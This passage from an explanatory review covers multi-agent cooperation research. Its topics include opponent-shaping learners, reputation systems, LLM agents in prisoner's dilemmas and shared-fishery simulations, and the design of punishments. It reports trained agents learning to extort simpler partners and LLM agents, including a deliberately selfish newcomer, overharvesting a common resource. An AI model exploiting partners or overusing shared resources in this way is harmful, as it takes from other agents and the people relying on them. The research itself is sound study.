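The last step must weigh these rewards correctly. In a batch of 100 games, one move has only about a hundredth of the influence on the partner's update, but that update affects all of the next 100 games. If the agent gives too much weight to the current game, it misses the benefit of influencing the partner and learns to defect. Meulemans and colleagues found that M-FOS gave the current game too much weight when they used it to train the same kind of network.

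The agent first learns to exploit its partner. Against independent learners, it develops an extortionate strategy, which rewards the partner for cooperating more but keeps the larger share of the gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agent encouraged its partner to cooperate in the early games and took advantage of it towards the end.

When two such agents meet, each faces a strategy that makes cooperating more worthwhile, so both learn to cooperate more. This works only if they also keep training with independent learners. In groups of only learning-aware agents, everyone ended up defecting, because the agents no longer saw anyone learn during their games and couldn't find out that reciprocity changes a partner's behaviour. In mixed groups, even agents that started out always defecting learned to cooperate.

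The same thing happened in CleanUp-Lite, the small river-cleaning game. Agents trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. Independent learners did more of the cleaning when they played with a learning-aware agent, but they still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because the river was cleaner and there were more apples.

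Learning-aware agents come to cooperate with each other by learning to exploit simpler agents, but their training gives them no reason to stop exploiting those simpler agents.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that the slow-learning partners aren't necessary. The agents played half of their 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one strategy. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had, so they learned to infer it from the partner's moves and adapt within the game.

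An agent that adapts this quickly is open to influence. When Weis and colleagues froze an agent that adapted well and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When they then trained two extorting agents against each other, both became cooperative. With the full mixture of partners, two learning methods led to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Two control experiments support this explanation. Agents ended up defecting when they trained only with another learning agent, and also when the researchers told them at the start of each game who their partner was. An agent that already knows its partner's identity doesn't need to watch how the partner plays, so the partner has a harder time influencing it during the game.

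### What each method has to see

The newest approach is to learn the learning rule itself. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a network called DUOS that takes the record of each match as input and outputs changes to the agent's chance of cooperating in each situation. They then freeze the network, and the agent uses it to learn from new partners. In tournaments covering five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Coins, DUOS had the highest average score, even though some rivals had access to their opponents' policies.

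| Method | What the agent uses about its partner |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Policy parameters, payoffs and learning rule |
| M-FOS | The partner's policy in simple games, or its rewards in Coins |
| COALA-PG | Moves over many games, with partners that learn between games in training |
| Weis and colleagues' method | Moves within one game, with varied partners in training |
| DUOS | Moves in each match; the partner's policy is used only in training |

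Methods now clearly need less private information than they did in 2018. With the last three, an agent could work from the file-sharing agents' delivery log without knowing what the other side earns. But the designer still has to supply suitable training partners, and the agent has to see what its partner did. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Meulemans and colleagues and by Weis and colleagues, agents saw every move correctly, so it is unclear how well this kind of cooperation would hold up if agents misread moves.

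DUOS also gets more help than its description suggests. In 40% of its training, the agent plays copies of itself, and each copy is credited with the average of the two payoffs. This directly rewards joint welfare, so self-interest alone doesn't explain why the agent cooperates with its copies. In another 40%, it plays independent learners and is credited only with its own payoff. That part of the training provides better evidence that it learned to influence a partner for selfish reasons.

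Lee and colleagues also trained opponents to exploit the rule and added them to its training partners over six rounds. A high tournament score alone wouldn't show how the rule performs against such opponents.

### When knowing the partner reduces cooperation

Weis and colleagues' agents stopped cooperating when they knew who they were playing, and knowing a partner's identity can have a similar effect in larger groups. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) studied 32 agents that each learned independently with a neural network. The benefit of cooperating was five times the cost, and each agent saw what its current partner had done in one or more earlier interactions.

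When agents chose their own partners and saw only one of each partner's past actions, also showing them the partner's identity reduced cooperation. Both players then cooperated in less than 30% of interactions. When agents saw five or ten past actions, both players cooperated in more than 50% of interactions, and showing identity no longer made a significant difference. Son and colleagues explain that defectors used identity to find unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliate. A longer record apparently makes defectors easier to recognise too.

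In a separate test with randomly assigned partners, agents with many possible partners defected more. When any two agents had more than about a 20% chance of being connected, most groups ended in complete mutual defection. An agent with few partners meets the same ones more often, so its behaviour has more influence on what they learn.

Agents can also respond to how a partner treated others. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to join a population that uses reputations. In each interaction, a donor decides how much to give, and the recipient then publicly rates the donor. Future partners use these ratings to decide how much to give that donor.

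Generosity benefits an agent only later, through other agents' decisions. The agent therefore builds its own models of how the others give and rate, using only public information. With these models, it can calculate how giving slightly more now would change its reputation, then what future partners give it, and then its own reward. It does the same for the ratings it gives others.

Lin and colleagues' agent reached 99% of the reward available under full cooperation, while several standard methods learned to always take the same action, whatever the partner's reputation. But the other members of the population followed fixed rules that already rewarded good behaviour. The result shows that a selfish agent can learn to fit into a reciprocal society, which is easier than creating one among agents that are all still learning.

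### Do language models reciprocate?

Language models can cooperate in a repeated game without being trained to, but their training data probably includes a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma. So a model that cooperates may be responding to its partner or repeating what people usually write about the game.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had each of four openly available models play a copy of itself for 50 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. The prompt showed each model its payoffs and named the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". They repeated each test 10 or 15 times and reported a distance from mutual defection. The approximate cooperation rates in the table are calculated from that distance, assuming that both copies cooperated equally often.

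| Instruction | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a move only | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reason step by step first | 2% | 0% | 22% | 15% |
| Reason privately first | 22% | 47% | 42% | 67% |

The three larger models cooperated in every round when they answered immediately, but much less when they reasoned first. Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, nearly always defected unless it could reason privately. Some of the averages in the last two rows come from runs that differed widely.

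Games between copies of a model can't show whether it reciprocates, because a model that always cooperates would produce the same record as one that plays tit-for-tat. In games between different models, two larger models kept cooperating with each other, but when one of the larger models played Llama-3-8B, its cooperation collapsed, so the larger models do respond to defection. These games don't show whether they would forgive a single mistake, because Llama-3-8B kept defecting.

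The larger models' cooperation depended on the action labels. They still cooperated when the researchers removed the name of the game, rescaled the payoffs, or deleted a sentence stating that mutual defection was the equilibrium, but this cooperation disappeared when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect". In 48 further games with random payoffs and neutral wording, no model cooperated consistently in any social dilemma. The models weren't good at playing selfishly either. Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of these games, and Llama-3-70B in none.

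Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the internal computation of Llama-3-8B. They converted its intermediate results into probabilities for the two moves and found that defection was more likely through the first three quarters of the network. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% in the later layers before falling to 39% in the last layer. The two largest models showed similar late swings. The researchers could also move Llama-3-8B from certain defection to almost certain cooperation by changing the strength of one internal signal.

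Much of these models' cooperation is therefore a reaction to familiar words. File-sharing agents would choose between "send" and "withhold", so their behaviour in a game with moves called "Cooperate" and "Defect" may be a poor predictor of whether they would share files. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may depend less on wording.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cite two studies with more favourable results. In Akata and others (2025), language models sustained cooperation in repeated games when given context. In Fontana and others (2025), Llama and GPT models cooperated more than people typically do and forgave readily. A fair test of reciprocity would combine neutral labels with a partner that defects once and then returns to cooperation, so that a model would have to both retaliate and forgive without the usual words to guide it.

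Newer models also have trouble with noise. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tests twelve combinations of model and prompt in populations of agents with aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitudes. When the three attitudes were equally common at the start, noise made aggressive outcomes more likely in all twelve cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and one prompt, the share of cooperative outcomes fell from 47% to 28%. With Claude 4.6 and another prompt, that share hardly changed.

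When two thirds of the agents were aggressive at the start, aggression won less than 67% of the time in every case without noise, so the other attitudes won more often than their starting share. With noise, aggression won between 52% and 77% of the time. Small samples can be misleading here. In an early set of 100 trials, noise seemed to make Gemini 3.1 Pro more cooperative, but the effect reversed with 500 trials.

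## How should agents that share a resource respond to overuse?

Agents that share a lake or a computing budget often can't retaliate against only the agent that took too much. They may notice that the stock has fallen without knowing who overused it, and if they respond by taking more themselves, they also hurt the agents that kept to their share. When two agents exchange files, by contrast, each can withhold its own file from a partner that defects without hurting anyone else.

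### Why tit-for-tat breaks down in a group

The simplest way to extend tit-for-tat to a group is to defect whenever anyone appeared to defect in the last round. Suppose each agent appears to defect by mistake in 1% of rounds. In a group of 50, each agent watches 49 others, and the chance that all of them appear to cooperate is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61%. These mistakes therefore trigger the rule in about 39% of rounds.

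| Agents in the group | Rounds in which an accident triggers the rule |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 200 | 86% |

An agent that responds to an accident by defecting makes everyone else defect in the next round, so cooperation among 50 such agents would usually end within a few rounds. Waiting until at least three others appear to defect cuts false triggers to 1.3% of rounds. But two agents can then overuse the resource indefinitely, because two defections alone never trigger a response.

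Retaliation can also destroy the resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource. In one scenario, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches, and the remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 tons are left and the lake is full again the next month.

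Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10 each. That leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. The table shows four possible responses in the second month.

| Response | Overuser's catch | Each other agent's catch | Fish at the start of month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tries to take 20 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| The others carry on as before | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| The others make room for the overuser | 20 | 5 | 80 |
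| The overuser sits out a month | 0 | 7.5 | 100 |

The lake runs out of fish at once if the other agents copy the overuser, and a month later if they ignore it. If they fish less to make room for it, the fish survive, but the overuser gets four times as much as anyone else. Only suspending the overuser restores the stock without rewarding overuse, and to do this the agents must know who took too much and be able to stop it from fishing.

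### Limits that follow the stock

The lake can collapse even if the overuser stops. If all five agents go back to taking 10 tons when the lake holds 80, the stock falls to 60, then 20, then nothing. A catch of 10 was cooperative when the lake was full, but at 80 tons the sustainable catch is only 8 each. Agents therefore have to define cooperation relative to the current stock, and an agent that can't see the stock may destroy it by following a rule that was cooperative last month.

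A lower limit protects against this. If each agent takes 7 tons, the group takes 35, and the lake recovers from any level above 70. One agent could even take 20 tons every month without reducing the stock of a full lake, since the total would be only 48. This gives the others time to find out who is responsible, but the group gives up 30% of the possible catch when everyone complies. Like forgiveness in the two-player game, the unused fish keep an accident from starting a collapse.

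### What language models do with a shared resource

Before researchers tested language models, they trained simpler agents to harvest a shared resource. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), by Julien Perolat and others, is an early example. GovSim follows it in reporting several measures, because no single measure is enough to describe the outcome. A group can keep its lake full by catching very little, or earn a good total that goes mostly to one agent.

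Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in three settings with the same arithmetic: a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river. Every agent in a group used the same model. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, while several smaller models used it up in the first month. These models are now old, but their failures are still informative.

Greed may not have been the main cause of overuse, since models asked to choose a harvest on their own, without a group, picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Telling the agents how much everyone could take before the stock shrank extended survival by four months on average. Without communication, the better models overused the resource by 22% more.

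In another test, a selfish newcomer joined four agents that had managed the resource for three months. Survival fell to 33.3% of runs, and catches became much less equal. In a run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first and reduced it after the others objected. The simulation published every agent's catch each month, an advantage that many real groups lack. Even so, the agents rarely mentioned punishment. All remarks about relationships, including those about punishment, made up only 1% of what they said.

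In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by not telling agents how catches affect future payoffs. Agents could see some of their peers' results, punish a peer at a cost to themselves, and vote on a shared rule for harvesting. In the first tests, which used simple programmed agents, cooperation collapsed faster when the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds.

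They then tested three language models with some of these options removed. Out of a possible 50 rounds, groups lasted an average of 16 with neither the vote nor information about peers' success, 27 with only the vote, and 18 with only the information. The information helped little, probably because an agent that overharvests looks successful until the stock runs out. The vote helped some models much more than others, and groups of GPT-4o agents lasted only 17 rounds with the vote alone.

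In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied groups of five agents, built on newer models, that shared a fishery. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round to survive. The agents could write laws as short computer programs, vote on them, and have the simulation enforce them. A law could cap catches, fine an agent or expel it.

When fish were plentiful, nobody starved in 75% of runs with laws, compared with 52.5% without them. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the study's six comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, laws made almost no difference. Nobody starved in 2.5% of runs with laws, and someone starved in every run without them.

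The agents often proposed expulsion but rarely approved it. Laws that would immediately expel a named agent made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of these laws passed, compared with 35% of catch limits. In a separate test, Rehm had models vote on versions of one expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when the ballot named an agent to be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the ballot named nobody and the expulsion would happen later. Groups may therefore find it easier to agree on penalties before anyone has broken a rule.

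### Methods that change what agents are rewarded for

A designer can change the rewards that agents learn from instead of punishing overuse after it happens. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained agents on a combined score that increases when others earn more and when earnings are more equal. One of their test games was Harvest, in which apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. These agents' earnings were higher in total and more equal than those of standard learners and of agents whose rewards were adjusted only for inequality. However, the method requires every agent to know what all the others earn.

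In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) present DRIVE, a method in which agents directly exchange information about their rewards. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference. Both then adjust the rewards they learn from.

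Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which an exploiter gets 0 and its victim gets −3, and the victim has been averaging −3. The exploiter reports 0, and the victim replies with −3 − 0 = −3. The exploiter adds this to its reward and the victim subtracts it. The victim now learns from a reward of 0 and the exploiter from −3, so exploitation no longer looks profitable to the exploiter.

Because the correction depends on the difference in rewards, it scales with the payoffs. In an earlier method, MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In the same game, a token must be worth at least 1, and if all payoffs become ten times larger, it must be worth at least 10. DRIVE needs no such adjustment. Altmann and colleagues prove that it makes cooperation individually worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma, but they do not prove that learning agents will always come to cooperate.

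| Method | What an agent needs from the others |
|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Their rewards |
| Wei and colleagues' method | Every agent's rewards |
| LIO, which learns how to reward others | Their actions and a full view of the game |
| MATE | Tokens from neighbours |
| DRIVE | Rewards that neighbours report |

DRIVE works only if the reports are honest. The exploiter in the example could claim to have earned −3 and avoid the correction. A difference in rewards also doesn't prove that anyone defected, since one boat may catch more from a better spot on the lake. These methods therefore suit agents that have a common owner or whose rewards someone can check. By contrast, the reputation-learning agent of Lin and colleagues needs only its own rewards and public records.

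### BitTorrent withholds from one peer at a time

The file-sharing protocol BitTorrent shows how reciprocity can work in a large group. People who download the same file also send pieces of it to one another. Each user's program sends data mainly to the few peers that have recently sent it data fastest. It also regularly picks another peer at random to send data to, which gives newcomers a chance to start and lets two programs that have stopped serving each other resume.

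A BitTorrent program can stop serving one peer without slowing down the others, because each upload goes to a particular peer. In effect, this turns a large group problem into many two-player exchanges. The same isn't true of fishing in a shared lake, where a fish left in the water is available to everyone.

BitTyrant, a modified program that researchers released in 2007, exploited a gap in this rule. Suppose a peer serves its four fastest suppliers, and the slowest of them sends it 10 units a second. A program that sends 30 units could send 11 and be served equally well, because the peer uses these rates only to rank its suppliers, not to decide how much to send each one. BitTyrant estimated how little it could send to each peer and used the spare capacity to get service from more peers. Sending the minimum is hard to punish because it isn't clearly defection, but the system depends on users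 who give more than they have to.

### How long should a punishment last?

A punishment deters overuse only if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects once gains T − R. Suppose the others detect this with probability d and then punish for K rounds, in each of which the agent gets P instead of R. Ignoring discounting, its expected loss is dK(R − P), so defection doesn't pay if

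K ≥ (T − R)/(d(R − P)).

With Axelrod's payoffs, the gain from defecting once (T − R) and the loss from each round of punishment (R − P) are both 2. If the others detect half of all defections, punishment must therefore last at least two rounds (K ≥ 2) to deter defection. The minimum is the same in the lake example, where an overuser gains 10 tons and loses 10 tons for each month of suspension.

Punishment also does harm when nobody defects. If 2% of cooperative rounds trigger a false alarm and each alarm leads to two rounds of punishment, there are four rounds of mistaken punishment for every 100 cooperative rounds, or about 4% of all rounds.

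False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because cooperating no longer guarantees an agent will avoid punishment. With two rounds of punishment (K = 2), an agent that always cooperates averages 2.92 points a round, while one that defects whenever it isn't being punished averages 3.00. A third round of punishment lowers these averages to 2.89 and 2.60, so always cooperating scores higher again. The next table uses Axelrod's payoffs.

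| Defections detected | Rounds needed with no false alarms | Rounds needed with 2% false alarms | Share of rounds spent punishing by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 4% |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 6% |
| 25% | 4 | 5 | 9% |
| 10% | 10 | 17 | 25% |

If the other agents detect no more than 4% of defections, no punishment is long enough to deter defection. Cooperators would suffer so many mistaken punishments that they would have little left to lose by defecting. When detection is poor, better monitoring therefore helps more than harsher punishment.

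Whether the punishment falls on everyone or only on the suspect matters even more in a large group. One example is a group of 50 agents with Axelrod's payoffs, a 1% error rate, and perfect detection of deliberate defection. If any apparent defection makes the whole group defect, each punishment has to last five rounds, and the group spends about two thirds of its time punishing accidents. Its members average about 1.7 points instead of 3. If the group punishes only the agent that appeared to defect, two rounds are enough, and each agent is mistakenly punished only 2% of the time.

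### Whom to accuse, and when

Targeted punishment depends on accurate accusations, but most accusations can be wrong even when the detector is fairly good. Suppose one of 50 agents overuses the resource. In each round, the detector flags the overuser with probability 50% and each innocent agent with probability 2%. On average, it makes 0.5 correct accusations and about one false accusation per round, so about two-thirds of its accusations are false.

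If the detector's errors are independent from round to round, about 7% of accusations are false when the group acts only after two flags in a row. But a constant overuser can then continue for six rounds on average before the group punishes it, instead of two, so a punishment has to last six rounds to cancel the gain. The rule is still worthwhile because an innocent agent loses only about 0.2% of its rounds to mistaken punishment. The group should also look at totals over a longer period to catch an agent that overuses only every other round.

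A group has to respond to overuse before the resource runs out. In the lake example, one overuser empties the lake in the third month if the others keep taking 10 tons. With a limit of 7 tons, an overuser who takes 20 can't shrink a full lake, so the group has time to collect evidence.

Someone also has to do the monitoring. In Gupta and colleagues' programmed model, each agent picks one peer at random per round, inspects it with probability m, and punishes a violation with probability p. On average, about one peer picks each agent per round, regardless of group size, so an overuser facing a penalty of β expects to lose at most m × p × β per round. If m and p are both one half and the penalty is 10, overuse is worthwhile when it brings in more than 2.5 per round.

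Punishing also lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each agent would rather leave it to others. If every agent does this, m and p fall and overuse becomes profitable. The group can avoid this by funding enforcement from fines or by assigning it to a monitor that doesn't harvest.

Penalties can start small and increase with repeated violations. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and pastures, included these graduated sanctions among her principles for governing a shared resource. A small first penalty does little harm to an agent that made a mistake, while repeated violations are less likely to be accidental and justify a longer suspension. However, a first offence may be worth committing if the penalty is smaller than the gain, so the group should at least take back the excess catch.

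The group should also announce in advance when a penalty will end. If everyone can see the start and end dates, nobody mistakes the punishment for a new defection. That mistake is how feuds start between two players with different records. When a suspended agent returns, its new limit should be based on the current stock, not on the limit it broke.

### Alternatives to withdrawing cooperation

| Response | Who bears the cost | What it requires | Main weakness |
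|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw cooperation | The whole group | Noticing overuse | Can destroy the resource |
| Fine or suspend the overuser | The overuser and the enforcers | Knowing who did it | False accusations |
| Choose other partners | The agent left out | Being able to leave or exclude | Doesn't protect a stock that stays open to everyone |
| Reputation | The overuser, later | Shared and reliable records | False or careless ratings |
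| Communication | Almost nobody | A common language | Agents can break promises |
| Contract | Whoever breaks it | Enforceable payments | Needs an outside enforcer |

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these approaches using six language models in four social dilemmas. They told each model to maximise its own points. The next table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, on a scale where 0% is what they get if all defect and 100% is what they get if all cooperate. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

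| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, showing the partner's own record | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation, also showing earlier partners' records | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

A mediator is a program that agents can ask to act for them. In the study's three-player public goods game, each player gets 1.5 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, and defecting always earns a player 0.5 more than cooperating. If the mediator cooperates for its users only when all three players use it, and otherwise defects, a player that stays out gets at most 1. This mediator is safe to use because it never cooperates for a player while someone else defects.

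A contract changes the payoffs directly. If a defector has to pay the other two players 0.6 in total, defecting against two cooperators earns 1.4 instead of 2, so it earns less than the 1.5 from cooperating. The penalty falls on the defector immediately, and nobody else needs to defect to punish them.

Reputation worked surprisingly badly. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet, and giving them more history made this worse. In a different setting, *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) reports that reputation and gossip kept cooperation from collapsing when agents could also choose their partners. Partner choice may explain the difference, because it lets agents act on a bad reputation without defecting themselves. But Son and colleagues found that partner choice can backfire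 if agents know who their partners are but little about their past behaviour.

None of Tewolde and colleagues' games involves a resource that can run out, and only one has more than two players. The experiment also assumes that mediators do what they promise and that players always make the payments in their contracts. When agents have different owners, enforcing these promises and payments may be the hardest part. Where they can be enforced, the results favour contracts and mediators over relying on each agent to retaliate.

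### When overuse isn't defection

Retaliation is the wrong response when agents overuse a resource because they don't understand it. Many of the models in GovSim couldn't work out a sustainable catch even on their own, and telling them the limit helped. Punishment gives such an agent a reason to change its behaviour but no information about what to do instead, and the agent may even overcorrect. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with fast-growing stocks, some groups that began with altruistic attitudes took too little and starved.

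Agents may also understand the game but fail to coordinate. The stag hunt gives players no temptation to exploit a cooperating partner, yet Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to choose the better outcome. Results from CleanUp-Lite also suggest a coordination problem, since switching to punishment didn't improve on constant cooperation there. A shared plan for who cleans, hunts or fishes would address this problem more directly than punishment.

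In other cases, there isn't enough for everyone. In Rehm's harshest setting, the lake's capacity falls to 56 units, which allows a sustainable catch of 28. Five agents need 35 between them to survive, so they overuse the lake even if each takes only the minimum, and rewards and punishments can't make up the 7-unit shortfall.

Rehm found that a reserve helped much more than the power to make laws alone. When the group started with 100 units in a common fund, the share of runs without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. In ten of the eleven successful runs, all five agents survived because they voted to share the reserve instead of expelling anyone. Letting the models reason at greater length worked equally well, but every successful group survived by expelling members.

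The case against retaliation is weaker, though, when overuse is deliberate. GovSim's selfish newcomer overused the resource on purpose, and discussion often failed to restrain it. A sensible first response to overuse is to state the limit and ask for an explanation, since this takes little effort and helps an agent that was merely confused. If the agent acknowledges the limit and keeps exceeding it, confusion is less likely and a penalty is easier to justify.

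### When agents disagree about what is fair

Agents can also punish each other in good faith. Suppose four crews on the lake each need 9 tons a month to cover their costs, and a fifth, larger crew needs 14. The total is 50 tons, which the lake can sustain. The fifth crew believes that catches should follow need, while the others believe in equal shares of 10 tons. They see 14 tons as overuse and suspend the fifth crew for two months. The fifth crew has kept to its own standard, so it sees the suspension as an unprovoked attack.

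Everyone agrees on the size of the catch, so more evidence doesn't settle this dispute. Waiting for a second violation doesn't help either, because the fifth boat exceeds the others' limit every time it fishes. With two-month suspensions, it would be excluded two thirds of the time. If it takes 20 tons when it returns to make up for the lost months, the others will see this as proof that they were right.

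Stastny and colleagues address such disputes between two players by letting an agent accept several standards of fairness, but this approach is harder to use in a group. If each of five boats chooses the acceptable standard that gives it the most, their claims can easily exceed what the lake can provide. The group needs one set of limits whose total is sustainable, even if its members disagree about the reasons for those limits.

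Agents can set such limits by vote, and voting improved survival in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. But four boats can always outvote the fifth, which then has little reason to comply unless it gets something in return. For example, the others could sell it part of their quotas. Each of them needs only 9 tons, so if each sells its spare ton, the fifth boat gets the 14 it needs and the total stays at 50.

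Voters in Rehm's study also cared about procedure. When a note said that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points. The proposed law met none of these conditions. Support fell by only 10 points when the note said the expelled agent would die. Rehm didn't test whether voters would support a penalty that met all three conditions. Even so, a warning would be useful in the fishing dispute because it would let the fifth boat explain its catch before the first suspension.
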